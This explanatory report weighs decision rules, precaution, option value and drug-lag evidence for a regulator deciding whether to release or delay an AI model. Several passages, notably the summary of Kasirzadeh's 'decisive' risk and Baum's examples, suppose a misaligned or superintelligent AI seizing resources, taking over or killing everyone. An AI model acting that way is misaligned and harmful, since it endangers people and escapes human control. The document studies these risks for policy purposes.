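With equal weights, the answer depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. Suppose she splits dangerous AI into two cases, a takeover by a misaligned system and a pandemic engineered with the model's help, and then weights all the cases equally again. Dangerous AI now has two-thirds of the weight instead of half. The regulator should now delay, although only the list of cases has changed. Sunstein calls the principle behind equal weights essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think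 them equal.

Under maximin, a danger that has nothing to do with the choice can reverse it. Suppose a war that neither option affects adds 11 percentage points to both risks in the case with safer AI and reckless rivals. The risk in that case is then 12 percent with release and 20.5 percent with delay. Because 20.5 percent is now the highest risk in the table, a regulator following maximin should release the model.

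Under minimax regret, an option the regulator rejects can still change which one it chooses. For example, the regulator could also consider a ten-year ban, which would lower the risk to 10 percent if AI is dangerous and rivals are cautious, but raise it to 30 percent in every other case. The ban's maximum regret is 29 points, so the regulator rejects it. But considering it raises the maximum regret of releasing the model from 8 points to 10, so the regulator switches from release to delay.

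People can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which of these defects matters most. Someone who favours maximin thinks a public authority should above all limit the worst that can happen to people. Someone who favours minimax regret cares most about avoiding a large mistake in either direction. Someone who maximises expected value treats a percentage point of risk as equally important wherever it falls. More research on AI would improve the numbers, but it would not settle which of these attitudes the regulator should take on the public's behalf. Sunstein finds the formal literature inconclusive and says it has not ruled out maximin.

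Better estimates may still remove the need to agree on a decision rule. If reckless rivals added 8 points of risk instead of 9, equal weights, maximin and minimax regret would all favour delay. The rules give different answers here partly because the two options are so close.

### Robust decision-making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have built a method called robust decision-making around this sort of observation. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a way to use computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the conditions under which it would fail, whereas an ordinary analysis starts with the probabilities and ends with the best policy.

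The analysts first agree with the participants on how to measure success. They then simulate the policy on a computer, often thousands of times, with different assumptions in each run. Statistical software searches the results for combinations of assumptions that explain most of the failures. The analysts describe these combinations as scenarios in plain terms, and the participants change the policy to deal with them. The analysts then test the new version in the same way. People consider probabilities late, if at all, when they ask how likely a scenario would have to be before they gave up the policy.

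A policy is robust if it does tolerably well over a wide range of assumptions, even if it is seldom the best. In the delay example, the participants might tolerate a regret of up to 2 points. Releasing the model then fails only if AI is dangerous and rivals are cautious, and delaying it fails only if AI is safer and rivals are reckless. Each option passes in three of the four cases, so counting passes does not help the regulator choose, but the failures can suggest how to improve an option. Since the delay fails only when rivals are reckless, the regulator might look for a version that binds them too.

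Suppose that the main rivals would agree to a shorter pause, which removes 40 percent of the original risk and adds 2 percentage points of risk regardless of the rivals' temperament. The total risk is then 14 percent if AI is dangerous and 2.6 percent if it is safer. This is never more than 2 points worse than the best available option. Searching for a third option in this way closely resembles the "innovate" step in risk-risk analysis. The example assumes that rivals agree to a shared pause and keep to it, which would be hard to achieve.

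Analysts have used the method for problems such as water supply, for which they have simulation models of rivers, rainfall and demand. For AI they would need models that predict the outcomes of a policy, with adjustable assumptions about the speed of progress, how much safety research can be done in a year, and how rivals respond. They would also need policies to test beyond release and delay. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models together and developing policies with the participants through deliberation. The sceptics and the worried group from the 2023 project on AI risk could each supply a model, and the analysts could look for policies that both groups would accept.

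*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes applying these methods to AI, but the necessary models are at an early stage. According to *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, existing work on AI scenarios is mostly about broad strategy and is much more illustrative than comprehensive. Running a model a thousand times also gives little protection against a failure that the model leaves out. Analysts can also assume probabilities without stating them. They treat the runs as equally likely if they prefer a policy because it succeeds in 90 percent of them, and they make a judgment about likelihood when they leave out far-fetched runs.

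### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws already contain a rule for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Statement drawn up by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on its proponents. Under the stronger version, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

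In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a burden of proof of this kind. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a risk to everyone alive would be far worse than either mistake. Price therefore thinks that those who want to set aside the catastrophic risks of AI need a much stronger case than those who raise them. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

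This is a good argument for investigating AI risk, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between two dangerous options. In the table, the risk of releasing the model is at least 1 percent, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. The risk of delaying it is at least 2.5 percent, so a regulator who applied the limit strictly could choose neither option.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this objection to the strong version in general. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. However, he calls the weak version "unobjectionable and important" in the Cato Institute article *Paralyzing Principle*.

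Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains, so a new technology's possible harms trouble them more than the benefits they might forgo. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, trust nature too much, and pay too little attention to probability. They also neglect the indirect effects of regulation. Someone preoccupied with misalignment will therefore think the principle requires delaying a model, while someone preoccupied with a foreign rival will think it requires hurrying.

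Defenders can reply that a sensible precautionary rule would apply only to the gravest dangers, and Sunstein himself has proposed one. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He relies partly on the difference between risk and uncertainty. He also thinks that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm of a catastrophe, and that politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits.

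This narrower rule is close to maximin. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive in some circumstances. His 2024 article draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner to describe those circumstances. Rawls thought maximin plausible if people cannot assign probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it secures, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the alternatives might bring. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it seems reasonable to give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of a bullet.

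Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the smallest chance of a worse outcome. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the probabilities are known. He grants that it has some force when people know that the probability falls within a low range. His own worry is that a society facing twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend so much on the first that it had nothing left for a serious harm with a 90 percent chance of happening.

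Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not mean sacrificing too much. The delay fits these conditions poorly. Its worst case is 19 percent, compared with 20 percent for the alternative, so the regulator would gain very little protection, whereas Gardiner's cautious gambler avoids being shot. Sunstein also expects that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a real catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn, but he says decision theory cannot specify the answer in the hardest cases.

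### Is the precautionary principle coherent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution fails even when it gives clear guidance, because it contradicts other principles of rational choice. He proved two theorems to this effect. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of the stronger one, in which a "fatal" outcome is any outcome below some threshold of badness:

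- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Trade-off, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some non-negligible cut in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
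- Dominance: people should not prefer an act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- Total order: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings never go round in a circle.

The precaution and trade-off premises conflict. Suppose one policy has a 5 percent chance of a fatal outcome and a good chance of curing several diseases, while a second is less likely to produce the cures and more likely to produce a more modest benefit. By the trade-off premise, the second policy is exactly as good as the first at some lower chance of the fatal outcome, say 3 percent. But if the gap between 5 and 3 percent is large enough to count, the precaution premise makes the second policy strictly better, which contradicts their being equally good. Peterson considered the other three premises reasonable and gave up precaution as a rule for choosing acts.

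Boyer-Kassem instead rejects the trade-off premise, which assumes that enough ordinary benefits can make up for any outcome, however bad. Anyone drawn to precaution denies this, so he is not surprised that the premise conflicts with precaution. He also objects that the premise treats all outcomes as commensurable, or measurable on one scale. An economic gain in one place and deaths in another may not be comparable in this way, and he doubts that balancing them would be fair.

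Peterson's proof requires a full ranking of acts, but Stewart shows that the conflict survives without one. Stewart's proof requires only that, from any list of options, a person can say which are acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable even if neither is better and they are not equally good, so the framework allows for incommensurable values. He restates precaution for pairs of acts that each have one catastrophic outcome, where neither catastrophe is preferable to the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one act is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, it is unacceptable when the other is available. His trade-off premise says that, for at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of them catastrophic, the act that is sufficiently more likely to bring the catastrophe is still acceptable. These two premises contradict each other directly,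 so the proof does not require dominance or a full ranking.

The proof is short because the first premise rules out in every case what the second allows in at least one. A firm believer in precaution can deny the second, as Boyer-Kassem does, and Stewart has not shown that this is irrational. But the believer must then hold that no benefit, however large, could justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe. How hard this is to accept depends on the word "sufficiently", which Peterson leaves undefined. If it means ten times as likely, the first premise covers few real choices, and it would not cover the choice between a 20 percent and a 19 percent risk. If it means a tenth more likely, the premise would rule out many policies that most people accept.

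Boyer-Kassem also argues that the theorem misses the cases where precaution matters most. Its premises require comparing the outcomes of acts, so they do not apply under ignorance, when people cannot list all the outcomes. Stewart answers that the list can be vague and provisional, and his proofs allow for events whose likelihoods nobody can compare. He doubts that the principle has any interesting use if people cannot specify the outcomes at all. He seems to be right about the AI delay, since people can name the catastrophes they fear even though they disagree about the odds.

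Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution premise is a poor version of the principle because it covers only the most likely way for each act to end fatally. He imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose that one repair kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10 percent, and the other kills them in any of five scenarios with a probability of about 4 percent each. Under Peterson's premise, the second repair is better because 4 percent is less than 10 percent, even though that repair's total risk is about 20 percent. Stewart's version avoids this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios that lead to the same catastrophe. It does not apply to acts with several different catastrophic outcomes, which a fuller principle would have to cover.

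Stewart also extends Peterson's other theorem, which uses a cruder form of precaution in which two acts are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose one policy has a 7 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, and another has these chances reversed. Both have a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so they are equally acceptable. But under a second premise, it is better, other things being equal, for the worse outcome to be less likely, so only the first policy is acceptable. Defenders of precaution can easily avoid this contradiction by dropping the clause about equal chances, and Stewart concedes that they might want to.

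He thinks precaution and trade-offs may conflict because people apply them at the same time, and he suggests applying them in order. The regulator first keeps every option that has the best expected value under at least one credible probability distribution, then applies maxmin expected utility to those that remain. If the credible chance of dangerous AI runs from 25 to 75 percent, both release and delay pass the first stage because each is best for part of the range, and the second stage selects delay. If no credible expert put the chance above 50 percent, only release would pass, so the precautionary second stage would not affect the choice.

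Other philosophers reverse the order and have people avoid catastrophe first, then maximise expected value. Stewart's order has the advantage that nobody ends up with a policy that isn't the best under any credible probability distribution. But it can also exclude a good compromise, because a policy that is a close second under every distribution fails at the first stage, however safe it is. An analyst using robust decision-making might well recommend that policy.

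## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The decision rules treated release and delay as a one-time choice. But a regulator who delays a model this year can still release it next year, and may never be able to take it back once it is released. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because better information may arrive before the deadline for choosing. It can be large, but it disappears if nobody learns anything in the meantime, and a regulation can also close off choices.

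### Kinds of irreversibility

Some physical changes, such as the extinction of a species, are permanent, and others are very slow to undo. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same, but its ecology will be different.

An investment is irreversible, or "sunk", when the investor cannot get the money back. A power company that has fitted equipment to clean its smoke can't recover much of the cost if the smoke turns out to be harmless.

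A political arrangement can become entrenched when it gives some people both the power to block a change and a reason to do so. A ruler who controls the courts can cancel the election that would remove him. Laws can also be hard to reverse, though less so. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and needed a second amendment, in 1933, to lift the ban. Reversal is physically possible in such cases, so how long they last depends on what other people will agree to, which is hard to predict.

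### Where option value comes from

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) brought the idea into environmental economics. In the paper's problem, a government chooses whether to develop a piece of wilderness now or leave the decision until later. Development would destroy the wilderness permanently, so the government keeps both options only if it waits.

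Suppose that in the next period developed land will be worth 10, and wild land will be worth either 0 or 16 with equal probability. A government that commits today compares 10 with the average of 8 and chooses development. A government that waits will keep the wilderness if it is worth 16 and develop it otherwise, so it expects (16 + 10)/2 = 13. The option value is the difference, 3. In general, if D and W are the later values of developed and wild land, the option value is E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]), where E means the average over possible outcomes. It is never negative, because choosing after seeing the values is at least as good as choosing before. The government should wait if the option value exceeds what it loses by leaving the land undeveloped for now.

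The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applied the idea to firms. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the factory's cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. Neither depends on a dislike of risk. In the example, the government gains from waiting even though it cares only about average outcomes.

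Waiting has option value only if the future is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker will learn something useful in time. Even then, waiting has drawbacks. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says investors should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

### A two-period example

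Suppose releasing an AI model would yield 1 unit of benefit this year and 20 units later. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case society loses 150 units and gets no later benefit. The expected value of releasing it now is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 4, so the release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Now suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The regulator gives up this year's benefit, then releases the model if it is safe and cancels it otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. It avoids an expected loss of 15 and gives up a benefit of 1, so it gains 14 over immediate release. If the test reveals nothing and the regulator releases the model anyway, waiting is worth 3, which is 1 less than immediate release because the year's benefit is lost.

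If the chance of danger is p, the gain from waiting for a perfect test is 150p − 1. The 20 units of later benefit do not affect this gain, because a safe model delivers them whether or not people wait. Bernanke later called this the "bad news principle". When an action is irreversible, the value of waiting depends on the outcomes that would make people regret acting. Waiting is better whenever p is above 1 in 150, or about 0.7 percent. People whose estimates range from 1 to 20 percent could therefore all agree to wait, even though the earlier comparison of risks was undecided over the same range.

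The example doesn't require a perfect test. If the test never fails a safe model and catches a dangerous one with probability s, waiting is worth 3 + 15s. This is more than 4 if the test catches more than one in fifteen dangerous models.

Waiting may not produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the government learns about the land whether or not anyone builds on it. Laboratory tests of AI fit this assumption, but some faults may show up only when millions of people use a model. If release is the only way to learn, the regulator learns nothing from a year's delay, and a small trial release may be better than either waiting or releasing to everyone.

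Rivals are a more serious problem for waiting. Let r be the probability that a rival releases a similar model during the year, so that the regulator's country faces the same danger without the benefit. That outcome is worth −0.1 × 150 = −15. Waiting is then worth (1 − r) × 18 − r × 15, or 18 − 33r, and it loses its advantage once r exceeds 14/33, about 42 percent. With a test that catches only half of dangerous models, that threshold falls to about 25 percent. The later benefit now matters too, because the country can lose it by waiting.

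This calculation assumes that releasing first keeps the rival's model off the market. If the rival would release anyway and add its own danger, releasing first saves only the benefit, and waiting remains the better choice until r reaches about 78 percent. The rival's response to being second can therefore matter as much as its chance of being first. In a real race, r would also depend on what each side expected the other to do.

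### Regulation can be irreversible too

So far the release has been the irreversible step, but opponents of regulation can use the same theory to argue that governments should wait before regulating. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, identifies two kinds of irreversibility that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Pollution may do lasting damage, which is a reason to act early, but a policy against it also commits society to costs that it cannot recover, which is a reason to wait until the damage is better understood.

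Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a hypothetical policy that costs $2 billion, all of it sunk, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years this will settle at either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $500 million. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is high has a net benefit $87 million greater.

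Changing one assumption can reverse this result. If the pollutant breaks down at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. A rule that is cheap to undo is therefore worth adopting sooner, which is one of the main arguments for writing rules that regulators can revise.

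The value of waiting can be large. In an earlier model, Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, assumed that the damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates randomly forever. The government should then adopt a policy only when its expected benefits are at least γ/(γ − 1) times its cost. If the damage has no trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2d/σ²), where d is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the damage. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the benefits must be twice the cost if volatility is 20 percent, and about 3.7 times the cost if it is 40 percent. In this model, greater uncertainty is a reason to regulate later, whereas the precautionary principle suggests regulating sooner.

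That model leaves out catastrophes. In his 2006 review of climate research, Pindyck found that studies which ignored catastrophe tended to favour moving slowly, while those which included it could support earlier and stricter action. But the studies that included catastrophe had largely assumed it instead of inferring it from evidence, so he concluded that the research did not settle how soon or how strictly to act. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) also note that a society which plans to learn before it acts carries a larger risk into the future.

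His explanation for the cautious results suggests how AI might differ. In his climate models, adopting the policy commits society to a large sunk cost, whereas another year of inaction adds only one year's emissions. With the AI model, another year of delay forfeits one year's benefit, while release commits society permanently. The comparison reverses again if the delay is likely to become permanent.

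Suppose no rival exists, but with probability b the regulator cannot lift the delay even after the model passes its test. Waiting is then worth 18 × (1 − b), which is better than immediate release until b reaches about 78 percent. A permanent delay does less harm in this example than a rival that gets ahead, because society loses the benefit but nobody is exposed to the danger. If both problems are present, and b and r are each 30 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 18 − 0.3 × 15 = 4.3, and it loses nearly all of its advantage over immediate release.

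### What would be hard to undo

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversibility, since nobody would be left to use any later information. Most other outcomes of AI policy are only partly irreversible, and they arise whichever option policymakers choose.

Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible, because the company cannot recall the copies. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still withdraw it, or publish the weights later. This favours keeping the weights private while a model's dangers are poorly understood, although outside researchers then have to wait and the company keeps more power. Waiting is worth much less if another developer has already published an equally capable model, because withholding the second set of weights no longer prevents anyone from getting the capability. Waiting also becomes less valuable as defences improve, since published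 copies may stop being dangerous.

Entrenched power is harder to classify as a risk of delay or of early release, because either could cause it. A delay may concentrate power in a rival or in the delay's enforcers, who may be reluctant to give it up, while an early release may give a company or government a lead that it uses to prevent competition. In each case the harm comes partly from losing the ability to correct the mistake, so an estimate of first-year damage would miss much of it.

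A ban on advanced AI need not be permanent, but several things could make it so. The agency that enforces it would have staff and a budget to protect. Companies selling older systems would gain from the lack of competition. Skilled researchers might move to other fields. Above all, people might never agree on what evidence would justify lifting it. An expiry date would help with some of this, but a legislature can renew the ban, and a country that fears its rivals may let it lapse before anyone has learned much.

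### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The two-period example has one dangerous step, and the regulator can stop before taking it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of danger "decisive". An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. In the decisive type, a superintelligent system usually causes an abrupt catastrophe by seizing resources to pursue its goal. In the "accumulative" type, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

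She illustrates the second version with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals exploit insecure household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

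Option value is a poorer guide to dangers that accumulate. A government can withdraw a chatbot or restrict a trading program, so each release looks nearly reversible on its own. But a regulator could approve every release on that basis and still pass a point of no return. Delaying a single model by a year would make little difference unless people used the year to repair the power grids and institutions that had become fragile. Unlike a sudden takeover, though, an accumulating danger gives some warning, because society can learn from the early disruptions.

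Kasirzadeh compares the build-up with greenhouse gases, so a pollution model by Harry Clarke and William Reed, which Pindyck describes, is relevant. In the model, a catastrophe can arrive at random and permanently reduce welfare to zero. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is the same however much people pollute, they should pollute more now, because restraint won't delay it. If the chance rises steeply with the stock of pollution, they should pollute less. If it rises only slowly, either could be right. Applying the model to AI would require knowing how much each additional deployment adds to the yearly chance of collapse, which nobody has measured.

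One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but it doesn't establish that the survivors could never rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential. Another objection is that such interactions are too complex to predict. She agrees that they are complex and argues that this calls for better monitoring and simulation. She proposes central control over the most advanced systems to address the sudden danger, and a network of sector regulators that share data to address the accumulating one. The regulators would need to know which thresholds to watch for, but she leaves setting them to later work.

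### Learning without experience

Societies usually learn to manage a danger by living through it. Regulators corrected the passenger air bag after dozens of deaths, and people who overuse a shared pasture or fishery can see it decline and agree on limits. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that rare global catastrophes are different. People judge risks partly by the examples they remember, and they have no such catastrophes to remember. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, and the threat of punishment or lawsuits does little to deter someone when the catastrophe might destroy the courts that would enforce it.

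He concludes that the best argument for early precaution is the inability to learn from experience, not uncertainty as such. This fits the theory of option value, since uncertainty alone can favour either acting or waiting, as Pindyck's examples show. The choice depends on whether the information can arrive before the harm. If it would arrive only with the catastrophe, regulators who wait will learn nothing in time. But postponing the dangerous step can still be useful if tests or theory might reveal the danger first.

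*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) recounts that before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some of the physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They had to rely on theory to assess this risk, because no smaller disaster could have shown them whether they were right. They calculated that the chance was exceptionally small, but their report still recommended further work. The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite.

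Baum calls such a choice a "great downside dilemma". If the technology works, it greatly improves human life, and if it fails, civilisation may perish. He applies this to artificial general intelligence and asks whether humanity should accept a 51 percent chance of doubling its population, with no loss in quality of life, against a 49 percent chance of killing everyone. The bet slightly raises the expected population, but a society that accepted it ten times would have about one chance in 840 of surviving.

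Refusing the technology may also be dangerous. In another of Baum's examples, the AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. If those are the only two options, launching the AI gives the better chance of survival. Waiting may be better still if it makes the AI safer. Suppose that the 60 percent is spread evenly over a century, or about 0.9 percent a year, and that a successful AI would remove the other dangers. Waiting a year then improves the overall chance of survival if it lowers the AI's own risk from 50 percent to below about 49.5 percent. If the 60 percent is concentrated in the next five years, a year's wait would have to lower the AI's risk to below about 40 percent. Baum suggests that improving the human condition in other ways, for example by reducing poverty or emissions, would make a desperate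 gamble on AI less attractive.

He also asks whether people would, or should, give up much of their computing technology to prevent an AI catastrophe, since doing so might itself severely limit civilisation's prospects. Wiener similarly warns that precautions against one rare catastrophe can lead to "potentially catastrophic risk-risk trade-offs". Wiener's argument for early precaution therefore applies to the dangers of the precautions as well as those of AI. Nobody can learn by trial and error how to survive a misaligned superintelligence, or a nuclear war that begins when one country tries to shut down another's data centres. A regulator who delays a model because its dangers would be irreversible also has to consider whether enforcing the delay could create irreversible dangers.

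## How drug-lag studies count the cost of delay

In the two-period example, society lost 1 unit of benefit by waiting a year, but that number was invented. Economists and pharmacologists have tried since the 1970s to measure the real loss from waiting for new medicines. They use the term "drug lag" for both the delay that the approval process causes in patients' access to a useful medicine and the harm done by that delay.

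### Two errors and their victims

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by rejecting or delaying a good one. A stricter approval standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Larger trials can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, but they take longer, so good drugs arrive later.

The victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify than the victims of a delayed one. Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the families of a bad drug's victims can testify and that people can blame a particular decision. Someone who dies because a drug came two years late looks like anyone else who died of the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. In the 1970s Alexander Schmidt, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said that Congress had held more hearings criticising drug approvals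 than his agency could count. He said he could not find one hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. An official who wanted to avoid criticism would therefore lean towards delay.

Nobody can identify the people who die because a drug was delayed, so analysts have to estimate their number. The simplest method multiplies the yearly deaths from a disease by the share that the drug would prevent and by the length of the delay in years. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a drug would prevent a fifth of those deaths, a two-year delay leads to 4,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

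That sum is right only for a drug that works, and the regulator doesn't know in advance which drugs do. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, report that by the 1970s fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became a product. If the regulator had released ten of them early, one might have saved many lives, but most of the others might have exposed patients to side effects for little or no benefit. Counting only the delays of successful drugs therefore overstates what patients would have gained from earlier release.

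### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Under a 1938 American law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it unless the agency objected within sixty days. The agency could not demand evidence that the drug worked.

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it adequately. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and ten women who took it early in pregnancy had deformed babies.

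Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and to show in well-controlled trials that it worked. They also lost the right to automatic approval after sixty days. The rules on human testing dealt directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. The requirement to prove effectiveness had less to do with thalidomide. The drug worked well enough as a sedative, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

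The new requirements were expensive. Seidman gives the example of the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Wardell's comparison with Britain

Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

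Counting the missing drugs does not show whether American patients were worse off, since some might have been useless or dangerous. According to Seidman, Wardell's *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974) reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs, surveyed British and American doctors, and examined the harm that side effects had done in Britain. It concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by its caution. The British doctors considered the drugs important, although doctors may overrate what they are used to prescribing. Most of the American doctors had not heard of the drugs.

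In 1973 an FDA official told a Senate subcommittee that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the agency considered a drug "known to be safe and effective" only once the evidence met its own standards. The next year another official conceded that some of the missing drugs offered potential gains. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which several of its staff blamed on a single distrustful reviewer. Part of the lag therefore came from how officials applied the law, and they could shorten that part without new legislation.

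Practolol, one of the missing drugs, shows how hard it is to classify a delay as good or bad. This heart drug, sold in Britain, suited some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the similar drug available in the United States. Doctors later discovered that practolol could damage the eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The delay deprived some Americans of a helpful treatment but protected others from an injury that nobody mentioned at the 1973 hearings.

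The gap lasted into the 1980s. *The drug lag* (1989) found that between 1977 and 1987 Britain was first to introduce 114 drugs and the United States 41. The difference in the number of drugs available in only one of the two countries had become much smaller, at 70 for Britain and 54 for the United States.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, compounds that no company has marketed before. American companies introduced about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

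To estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model in which companies introduce more drugs after demand for medicine grows. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to forecast the following years. The forecast was well above the actual number of new drugs, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

Peltzman then estimated what consumers had gained and lost from the law. If companies had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen once doctors learned how well it worked. Peltzman compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little change, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. He estimated that it saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. But he also estimated that they lost $300 million to $400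 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

These figures measure consumer surplus (the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay), not deaths. Peltzman was much less definite about safety. He thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary advance. Still, he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs.

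Grabowski and his colleagues criticised Peltzman for attributing the whole shortfall to regulation, because other things had changed at the same time. Companies might have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and safety tests had become more sophisticated and more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that this fear alone would have reduced the number of new drugs, even if the FDA had done nothing.

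Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control to separate these causes. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except American regulation, the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In their more detailed models, the law raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in costs. The true effect may be larger, since Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation, but his method could not measure how much.

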